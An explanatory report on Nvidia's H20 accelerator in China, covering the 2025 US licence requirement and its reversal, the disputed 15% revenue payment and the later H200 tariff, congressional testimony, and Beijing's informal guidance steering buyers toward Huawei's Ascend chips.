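# Nvidia's H20 chip in China: the 2025 ban, its reversal, the 15% payment and demand for Huawei's Ascend chips

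## The H20, the Ascend chips and the US decisions of April to July 2025

The H20 is an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for training or running AI models. Nvidia built it for the Chinese market, with performance just below the US export limits of October 2023. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed an export licence to ship the H20 to China. In July the government promised to grant such licences, and in August it made them conditional on a payment of 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. The main domestic alternative came from Huawei, whose leading accelerators of 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B and 910C, so each of these decisions also affected Chinese demand for Ascend chips.

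### Training, inference and memory

Buyers use accelerators for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, over a very large body of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. Training mostly needs fast arithmetic, as Huawei's engineers explain in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), while inference is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

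This is because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each one. If the weights take up 40 gigabytes, a chip with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second can read them at most 100 times a second, so a single user gets at most 100 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. At 1.6 terabytes per second, the limit is 40. Operators can get more tokens from each reading of the weights by serving many users in one batch, though with large batches arithmetic can become the bottleneck again. Arithmetic speed also matters when the model first reads a long prompt, because the chip processes all of the prompt's tokens together. Most accelerators get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor.

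The H20 is slow at arithmetic but can still be a good buy for inference. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference. The H100 is a much more powerful Nvidia chip that the US had already barred from China. The H20 has 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and the H100 has 3.35, a ratio of 1.19, so the 20% figure appears to describe work limited only by bandwidth. The H100 is far ahead in training.

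### How the H20 passed the October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, set the limits that Nvidia designed around. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS defined two measures. Total processing performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, using the highest result if the chip supports several bit lengths. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres, for dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors.

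Specifications that trade publications have carried since November 2023 put the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Both give the same total:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's Hopper die measures about 814 square millimetres, so the chip's performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. BIS required a licence for a data-centre chip that met any one of four tests.

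| Total processing performance | Performance density | The H20 (2,368 and 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | far below |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | density too low |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 32 points short on performance |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | density too low |

The third row shaped the chip's design. With a density of 2.9, the H20 was already within that row's density range, so a 1.4% increase in speed would have brought it under export controls. The result does not depend on the exact size of the die, which would have to be smaller than 740 square millimetres for the last test to apply.

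The H20's speed figure of 2,368 agrees with other published figures. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, put the H200 at over six times the H20's processing power. The H200, which Washington later agreed to let into China in return for a 25% cut, has the same logic die as the H100, according to the Institute for Progress. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), from the research firm Rhodium Group, described the H20 as below the BIS threshold and equated a total processing performance of 790 million with roughly 50,000 H100s. That works out to about 15,800 per H100, or 6.7 times the H20's figure.

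Nvidia designed the H20 to take advantage of a gap in BIS's export controls. The original controls of October 2022 also restricted chips based on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS dropped that criterion in 2023, as the National Law Review noted at the time, and the new limits did not cover memory bandwidth. Nvidia could therefore reduce the chip's processing power and keep its fast memory.

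### The H20 beside the Ascend 910B and 910C

Specifications for Huawei's chips are harder to establish. The company has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which uses an academic teardown estimate of 353 to 399 teraFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) at 16 bits. The 910C packages two 910B processors together. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) documents its two-die construction. Two technical papers that report running software on the two-die chip, *AMLA* (2025) and *SMC-AI* (2026), both list 64 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for each die. The 910B's memory figures below are those of one such die, and the 910C's speed is calculated as twice the 910B estimate.

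| Chip | Peak speed at 16 bits (teraFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | Trade-press specifications |
| Ascend 910B | 353–399 | 64 | 1.6 | Speed: *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*; memory: one die in *AMLA* |
| Ascend 910C | about 706–798 | 128 | 3.2 | Speed: twice the 910B; memory: *AMLA* and *SMC-AI* |

On paper, Huawei's older 910B does arithmetic more than twice as fast as the H20, and the 910C about five times as fast. The 910B scores at least 5,600 by the BIS formula, so Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell a chip that fast to China. The H20 has 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910B and a quarter more than the 910C. This gave Chinese companies a technical reason to prefer the H20 if they mainly wanted to serve models to users, and a weaker reason if they wanted to train them. These are peak figures,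 and how much of the peak a customer gets depends on the software and on how well the chips work together in large groups. Buyers had long experience with Nvidia in both areas.

### The April licence requirement

On 15 April, Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to export H20 chips to China. It did so in a Form 8-K, which US-listed companies use to report sudden material news. The US government had told Nvidia about the requirement on 9 April and said on 14 April that it would stay in force indefinitely. The government cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer or diverted to one. The news came as a surprise. *US govt imposes restrictions on Nvidia H20s*, published by Data Center Dynamics, cited reports from earlier that week that the administration had decided to spare the chip after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago,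 President Trump's Florida club.

The licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's quarterly report. It applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. It also applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in those places, wherever the company took delivery. The government had therefore brought back the interconnect test that BIS removed in 2023 and added one for memory bandwidth, the quality that made the H20 attractive. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in accelerators, reported a day after Nvidia that a new licence requirement covered the MI308, its own chip for China, and that it might have to take charges of up to about $800 million.

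BIS did this without publishing a rule. The export regulations let it tell an individual company that a particular export needs a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will go to a prohibited use. Exporters call this notice an "is informed" letter. It binds the company that receives it, can take effect at once, and requires neither public comment nor a change to the published control list. Section 744.23 of the regulations, which covers supercomputers and advanced chipmaking, gives BIS one such power, and the Institute for Progress urged BIS to use it against the H20. Nvidia did not name the legal basis in its 8-K, but the supercomputer rationale and the list of countries both fit section 744.23. Nvidia had also received such a notice in 2023, when the government informed it of an extra licence requirement for some A100 and H100 sales, including to parts of the Middle East.

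Investors treated the licence requirement as a ban, although formally Nvidia could still apply for licences, and its shares fell almost 7% on 16 April. They had reason to, because the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to export the advanced chips it already controlled to China under a presumption of denial, and this nearest precedent suggested refusal. The requirement was also "indefinite", which ruled out a short pause for review. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that there was no grace period for selling existing stock. On the same call Huang spoke of an "export ban" and said that Nvidia could not cut the Hopper design down any further to comply.

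### What the requirement cost Nvidia

The notice arrived 18 days before the end of Nvidia's fiscal quarter. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion that quarter before the notice and a further $2.5 billion that it could not ship. With those shipments, the H20 would have brought in $7.1 billion, about 15% of the company's revenue for the quarter.

The write-down is separate from the lost sales. It covers chips and components that Nvidia had already made or committed to buy, and for which it no longer had a customer. In the 8-K, the company warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion, but it booked $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. The charge reduced its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to 61.0%. Without the charge, the margin would have been 71.3%.

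Nvidia forecast revenue of $45 billion for the following quarter, to late July, and said this reflected a loss of about $8.0 billion in H20 sales. Adding the $2.5 billion brings the forgone revenue to $10.5 billion in under four months. The $8.0 billion is Nvidia's own estimate of lost sales, made while it was arguing against the policy. The estimate is broadly in line with the previous quarter's $7.1 billion, but that figure may overstate normal demand. *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that customers had stockpiled H20s ahead of the curbs, so some of the spring's demand had probably been brought forward from the summer.

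Nvidia (2025) sold no H20s to customers based in China that quarter. Kress had told analysts in May that the chip had no market outside China, but Nvidia sold about $650 million worth to one customer elsewhere, which let it release $180 million of what it had set aside.

### The July reversal

Nvidia pressed hardest for a change in policy. Huang had argued on the May call that China would build advanced AI with or without American chips, and that keeping US competitors out only strengthened Chinese chipmakers. He made the same case to Trump at a White House meeting on 10 July. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, publicly made a similar argument, focused on Huawei.

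On 14 July Nvidia announced it was applying to sell the H20 in China again. It said the US government had assured it that the licences would be granted, and that it hoped to start deliveries soon. AMD said the Commerce Department would now review its applications for the MI308.

Two cabinet members explained the decision as part of the trade negotiations with China. The two countries had agreed a tariff truce in Geneva in May and a framework for carrying it out in London in June. Chinese exports of rare earths and rare-earth magnets were among the main American concerns. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the H20 controls as a bargaining chip in those talks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the renewed sales to the deal on magnets. He added that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the US wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology.

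This explanation is hard to reconcile with the one from April, when the government cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 had not changed in the three months since. Both explanations could be true if the risk was real but small enough to accept in exchange for magnets. Still, a buyer in China could reasonably conclude that Washington might block H20 sales again the next time the talks went badly.

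The licences also came more slowly than the announcement suggested. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, Kress said that the government had started reviewing applications only in late July and that a select number of Chinese customers had received licences in the past few weeks. Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under those licences, more than six weeks after the announcement. Kress said that $2 billion to $5 billion worth could ship in the current quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, but she left the chip out of the forecast. Officials had told the company that they expected 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, but they had not published a regulation requiring this.

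## The 15% payment to the US government and the dispute over its legality

The 15% figure came from a White House meeting between Trump and Huang on 6 August 2025, when Nvidia's H20 licence applications were still pending at the Commerce Department. Trump told reporters on 11 August that he had asked for 20% of the revenue in return for approving the sales, and that he agreed when Huang asked whether he would take 15%. The Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences on 8 August. AMD accepted the same terms for the MI308.

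The Financial Times first reported the arrangement on 10 August. The government published no contract, order or regulation, so outsiders did not know what counted as revenue, when the money was due or which account would receive it. On 12 August, after the Commerce Department had issued the first licences, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the department was still working out the arrangement's legality and mechanics.

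### How much money was at stake

If the arrangement had covered the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter to late April 2025, the government would have received:

0.15 × $4.6 billion = $690 million

Kress thought $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips might ship in the autumn quarter, which would have yielded $300 million to $750 million for the government. Because the payment is 15% of revenue, it takes more than 15% of profit. If a hypothetical chip sold for $10,000 and cost $5,000 to make, Nvidia would pay $1,500 of its $5,000 gross profit, or 30%.

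Very little of the 15% payment ever came due, because H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to late October, largely as a result of Beijing's opposition. A 15% share of that is $7.5 million. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia put the officials' demand at "15% or more" and warned that it could expose the company to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay. The government had still not published a regulation by the time of the November report. Neither report records a payment, although $7.5 million is small enough that Nvidia would not have had to list it separately.

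AMD may have owed more. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was prepared to pay the 15%. AMD later reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of the year, which would have made the government's share about $58.5 million. AMD did not say in its earnings release whether it had paid.

### The administration's case

Trump called the H20 obsolete and said China already had an equivalent under another name. If the chip was that old, selling it would do the United States little harm. He also argued that the country should get something in return for lifting the restriction, since doing so was worth a great deal to Nvidia. Bessent called the arrangement a beta test that the government might extend to other industries.

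The legal argument for the payment is that the government's power to refuse an export licence includes the power to grant one in exchange for payment. No company has a right to an export licence, and the government could have turned down every H20 application. Nvidia was better off with 85% of the revenue than with none, and the Treasury was better off too.

### The Export Clause

The Constitution bars the federal government from imposing a "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". Southern delegates insisted on this clause in 1787 because their states depended on exported crops. Peter Harrell, a former official in the Biden White House, cited the clause as soon as news of the 15% payment broke.

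To show that the Export Clause covers the 15% payment, critics have to prove that it is a compulsory charge on exports, that it is a tax rather than a fee for a service, and that the chips are exported from a US state. The charge clearly falls on exports, since Nvidia would owe it only on chips sold to China. It also looks compulsory if Nvidia could not get licences without agreeing to it.

The Supreme Court distinguished taxes from user fees in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). Congress had charged shippers 0.125% of the value of their cargo to pay for harbour maintenance, and the government defended this as a user fee. The Court ruled unanimously that, for exports, it was a tax. A user fee has to match fairly what the exporter uses, and the value of a ship's cargo is a poor measure of how much harbour maintenance the ship needs. The Court had allowed a charge for stamps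 on packages of export tobacco in *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), but that charge was fixed regardless of the tobacco's value.

By that test, the 15% looks like a tax. Nvidia would owe $1.5 million on a licensed order of $10 million and $150 million on an order of $1 billion, though officials might do about the same work to review each. Congress could not fix the problem by passing a law, because the clause also binds Congress.

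The government has a better defence based on where the chips are made and shipped. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and an H20 can reach a Chinese customer without entering the United States. American export controls still apply to such a chip because it depends on US technology, but it is hard to call it an article exported "from any State". The harbour and tobacco cases both involved goods leaving the United States, so they do not settle the point. If a court accepted this defence, much of the constitutional case would fail.

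### The ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most BIS controls, bars the government from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The objection based on this statute does not depend on where the chips are made.

Defenders of the payment can argue that the ban does not cover it, because Nvidia would pay a share of later sales, after the Commerce Department had finished considering the application. That reading is possible but narrow, since "in connection with" is a broad phrase and, by Trump's own account, he asked for the money as the price of approval. Even if the ban did not apply, the government would still need a law that lets it collect the money. Congress could fix the statutory problem by amending the act, but it could not fix the constitutional one that way.

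### Selling exceptions to a security control

Many critics objected more to the payment's effect on export controls than to its legal basis. The payment does not make an H20 less useful in a Chinese supercomputer, so it did nothing to reduce the risk that the government cited in April. If that risk was trivial, the government had little reason to require a licence. The arrangement also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, asked whether Washington would next let Lockheed Martin sell F-35 fighters to China in return for a commission.

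Democrats had made a version of this argument before the 15% deal. In a letter of 28 July 2025, released by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks objected to Bessent's description of the H20 controls as a negotiating chip. They said it contradicted sworn testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and signalled to other countries that American safeguards were negotiable. After the August deal, Krishnamoorthi said that export controls were neither bargaining chips nor casino chips (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Newsweek). John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, also warned against a precedent that would reward the government for granting licences.

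The administration can argue that it already weighs security against commercial and diplomatic interests when it decides on licences, and that a payment only makes the trade-off explicit. This is a fair argument for a chip that poses little risk, but it leaves open how officials would keep the revenue from influencing their judgement of a more powerful chip.

### Voluntary payment and the right to sue

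Nvidia must pay to get a licence, so the payment is not a gift, even though Huang bargained over the rate and Nvidia could have given up the Chinese market. If Nvidia had freely chosen to pay, the payment would be neither a tax nor a fee. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a demand for money in return for a land-use permit can be unconstitutional even if the government could have refused the permit. That case concerned property rights, so it supports the critics only by analogy.

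The payment is also hard to challenge in court, partly because few parties can sue. A plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury of its own. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest injury, but they want more licences from the same officials. Ordinary taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government raises or spends money, and individual members of Congress usually lack standing to defend the legislature's powers. A shareholder could sue on the company's behalf but would normally have to show that the board was wrong not to. A rival chipmaker that lost a licence because it refused to pay would have a better claim, but no such company has come forward. Congress also exempted licensing decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, so challengers can bring only constitutional claims and claims that officials acted wholly outside their powers.

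United States Shoe got around these difficulties by paying the harbour charge and then suing for a refund. Nvidia or AMD could do the same, though Nvidia would have nothing to recover if it never paid. Companies generally have six years to sue for money that the government took illegally, so a lawsuit could come well after the Trump administration has left office.

### The H200 and the 25% tariff

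The government used a different legal form for the H200 payment. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell this stronger chip to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would take 25%. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review and required a laboratory in the United States to test them before they went to China. The same week Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds.

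An H200 made in Taiwan enters the United States for testing, Nvidia pays the 25% duty when it arrives, and the chip then leaves for China. The Constitution allows import duties, and Nvidia pays this one to customs instead of paying BIS for a licence. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but Trump's order ruled that out.

Critics can still call this an export tax in disguise. The order exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the duty falls mainly on chips bound for China, which enter the United States only because BIS requires them to be tested there. This route also weakens the geographical defence, because these chips do leave from an American state. Still, the 25% tariff has a published legal basis, which the 15% payment lacked. It does not resolve the legal problems with the H20 arrangement, because it covers chips with a total processing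 performance many times the H20's 2,368.

Press accounts are often unclear about the payment's legal form. Cameron calls the 25% a licensing fee, and Meeks described it on television as a rule that made companies pay for a licence, according to Raw Story's *Stunning Trump scheme to profit from chips scandal unveiled behind closed doors* (2026). *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, from the newsletter The Intellectualist (2026), reports that Meeks described it as a tariff, which matches the January order.

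### The December 2026 testimony

Congress began to question Nvidia's executives about these payments at the end of 2026. Huang spoke to members of two House committees under oath on 1 December. He had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, but the board reinstated him on 22 November, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia General Counsel Questioned Huang's Return as CEO* (2026). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave his own interview on 2 December.

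The committees' Republican chairmen released Huang's transcript on 4 December. The 13 highlights in House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) omit the payment, but Cameron quotes the passage about it. Huang said that Trump "started at 50 percent", that he himself suggested 15%, and that "when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that". All three figures concern the H200, but they are easily confused with the H20 figures because 15% appears in both negotiations.

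| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's opening request | 20% | 50% |
| Huang's counter-offer | 15% | 15% |
| Outcome | 15% | 25% |
| Legal form | No published regulation | Import tariff, with testing in the US |
| Who gave the account | Trump, to reporters in August 2025 | Huang, under oath in December 2026 |

Raw Story quotes Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying that Trump's H200 request was for half of the profit, while Cameron describes it as half of the proceeds. Half of the proceeds would take the entire gross profit on the $10,000 chip in the earlier example.

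The new evidence about the H20 is weaker. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026) reports that, according to Meeks, Teter thought the government's share of H20 sales was illegal. The outlet's other article, published 13 minutes later, presents "illegal" as Meeks's own description. Neither article quotes him directly. In the television interview, which recorded his words, Meeks was discussing the H200. He said that Teter had at first objected and that the two sides then had to find a way "to get around the Constitution". The Intellectualist reports that he said Teter saw no legal or constitutional basis for giving profits directly to the government.

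If Teter did object to direct payments in general, his objection would also apply to the H20 and would help explain the switch to a tariff. Nvidia already saw a legal risk in August 2025, when it warned about litigation. But the claim about Teter's view of the H20 is second-hand, from a political opponent of the arrangement. The Republican summary of his interview, House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), does not mention the payment. It reports that Teter gave Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese buyers Kessler's draft security conditions for H200 sales, then relayed their edits to US officials.

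Meeks also linked the H200 approval to a donation. In House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), he said Huang had testified that the administration asked Nvidia to contribute to Trump's White House ballroom, and that Nvidia did so shortly before the approval. Huang told the committees that the $25 million donation and the approval were unrelated, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Meeks will chair the Foreign Affairs Committee in the new Congress and has promised to continue the inquiry, with more hearings planned for January 2027, according to ABC News's *'This is only the beginning'* (2026).

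## Why Beijing discouraged H20 purchases

Chinese regulators helped keep H20 sales very low in the autumn of 2025, but they never published a ban. They summoned Nvidia over security concerns, then privately told Chinese companies to hold back on purchases. Most of the public information about these instructions comes from press reports citing unnamed sources.

### The steps from July to November 2025

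| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | The Ministry of State Security warns of "backdoors" in foreign chips | Published |
| 31 July | The internet regulator summons Nvidia over the H20 | Published |
| August | Regulators question H20 buyers and advise against orders | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September | The market regulator issues a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke antitrust law | Published |
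| September | The internet regulator tells firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip | Unnamed sources |
| October | Customs officers step up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports | Unnamed sources |
| November | Officials tell state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips | Unnamed sources |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data-security regulator, told Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and submit supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). A summons is not a penalty in Chinese law. Even if the CAC had then found an unrepaired security flaw, it could have fined Nvidia at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

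The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company 51 days later. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned firms, then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many private companies became wary of them.

Press accounts of the August contacts differ on how far regulators went. Reuters reported that officials had called in Tencent, ByteDance and other firms to ask why they needed the H20, but had not ordered them to stop buying it. Bloomberg described written notices in which officials asked why buyers could not use domestic chips and warned more strongly against using the H20 for government or national-security work. The Information reported that the CAC had told more than a dozen companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, to suspend their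 Nvidia purchases. All three reports could be accurate if different officials held separate meetings, or if pressure increased during the month.

In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a less powerful Nvidia chip also made for China. The newspaper reported the customs checks in October. In November, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them.

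### How window guidance works

Chinese regulators often steer companies through window guidance, informal instructions given in meetings, phone calls or unpublished notices. The term comes from central banking, where it referred to telling banks how much to lend.

Companies follow window guidance because the officials who give it also control approvals they need. To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, for example, a company has to pass a CAC security assessment and register the service. Alibaba could defy the CAC over an H20 order without breaking any published rule, but it would soon need the CAC's approval for something else. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, reportedly after the CAC had urged it to wait. Within days of the listing, the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan for data violations.

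Informal instructions also suit the government. Officials can be strict with a ministry's contractor and lenient with a private AI laboratory, and they can change course without repealing anything. Companies have no published decision to appeal, and foreign governments have no text to contest in trade talks. But companies may keep testing how firm the instructions are. Reuters reported in early September that Alibaba and ByteDance still wanted H20s and were seeking assurances that Nvidia was processing their orders.

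### The security case

In its statement, the CAC said US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said US specialists had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

In May 2025 two members of the House of Representatives, Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to include mechanisms for detecting smuggling. The bill had not advanced by the time of the summons, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks. Foster, a physicist, had told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

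A location check can work without a satellite receiver. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres:

10 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Beijing is about 2,100 kilometres from Tokyo, so a chip there could not respond to a Tokyo server in less than about 21 milliseconds. An exporter could use this delay to detect a chip that a buyer had registered in Tokyo and moved to Beijing. Remote shutdown requires more than this timing check, because the chip must turn off on an outside command or when it stops receiving permission to run.

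Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a blog post on 5 August and argued against building kill switches into chips. The CAC published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

The evidence on location tracking is more mixed. The H20 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper family, which introduced hardware that lets an accelerator prove its identity with a built-in key. A location check could use that hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had developed monitoring software that could show where chips were. Customers could choose whether to install it. This evidence supports the CAC's claim that the tracking technology was mature, but it does not show that H20s already in China were reporting their location or that anyone could switch them off.

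Reuters reported that some officials also feared the information Nvidia requested from buyers for US licence reviews could include sensitive details about the buyers' clients. Export licensing involves questions about who will use a product and for what, so this risk existed even if the chip itself was harmless.

### Lutnick's remark

The Financial Times reported on 21 August that the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry had discouraged H20 purchases partly out of anger at remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which some senior leaders found insulting. On 15 July, the day after Nvidia announced the reversal, Lutnick told CNBC that the US should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

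Anger at the remark may explain why regulators pressed harder in the summer of 2025, since the Ministry of State Security issued its warning six days after the interview and the CAC summoned Nvidia ten days after that. But it does not explain what they did before and after that summer. Bloomberg had reported in September 2024, ten months before the remark, that regulators were already using window guidance to steer companies away from the H20 and towards domestic chips. They were still adding restrictions in November 2025, after Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed a new trade truce.

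Lutnick also gave Chinese officials a practical reason to object when he said publicly that the sales were meant to keep China dependent. Supporters of domestic chips had already been warning about this dependence.

### Bargaining for better chips

Beijing may also have refused the H20 to get a better offer. China's commerce ministry denied that Washington had lifted the ban at China's request, as Geopolitechs notes. The ministry would have had good reason to deny this during negotiations, because Bessent and Lutnick were presenting the H20 as a concession to China in the trade talks. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese officials wanted the US to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers need. The antitrust finding against Nvidia came out during trade talks in Madrid.

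Trump made China a better offer in December 2025 by agreeing to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. If Beijing had mainly been holding out for a stronger chip, it should have accepted quickly. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 was not allowed in. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

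Beijing could still have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or for memory chips. This explanation is hard to test because almost any refusal to buy the H20 would fit it.

### Protecting domestic chipmakers

The aim of supporting domestic chipmakers explains more of Beijing's conduct, including its later rationing of the H200. A government with that aim would restrict foreign chips most where local ones can do the work, and let some in where they cannot. Chinese chips could already handle inference, the H20's main use, but Chinese developers had fewer alternatives for training, where the H200 is far better than the H20.

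In July 2026 Beijing told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that each had to apply, stating how many it wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. That was less than half of what companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said that Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

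The first deliveries under this system went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. A company could therefore use H200s in an overseas data centre and still need domestic chips at home.

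By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because even at $20,000 each the chips would be worth $12 billion, several times what Nvidia reported selling to China in the six months to late October. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sales to Chinese customers, or the sources may have overstated the number.

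Beijing's treatment of the H200 also weakens the security explanation. H200s pass through an American laboratory on their way to China, so the US government has a better opportunity to tamper with them than it had with H20s shipped from Taiwan. If fear of backdoors had been the main reason for the guidance, Beijing should have been stricter with the H200, but it let leading AI companies import some. Security does help explain why officials gave their strongest warnings about government work. They may well have believed the risk was real and still accepted it when a private company needed chips for training.

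### What Nvidia sold

Nvidia had a large stock of H20s when Beijing began discouraging purchases. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the company held 600,000 to 700,000 and had ordered 300,000 more from TSMC. In late August, press reports said Nvidia had asked suppliers to stop work on the chip.

Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to late July 2025. Kress called the following quarter's sales "insignificant", according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Nvidia sold $50 million of H20s that quarter, which would be roughly 4,000 to 5,000 chips at the price of $10,000 to $12,000 reported by Reuters. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected essentially no data-centre chip sales to China in the quarter after that.

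The $650 million sale to a customer outside China would have been another 54,000 to 65,000 chips. Together, these sales come to about a tenth of the reported stock. Nvidia had already taken its $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips and materials in the spring, so Beijing's guidance mostly deprived it of the chance to recover that money and make new sales.

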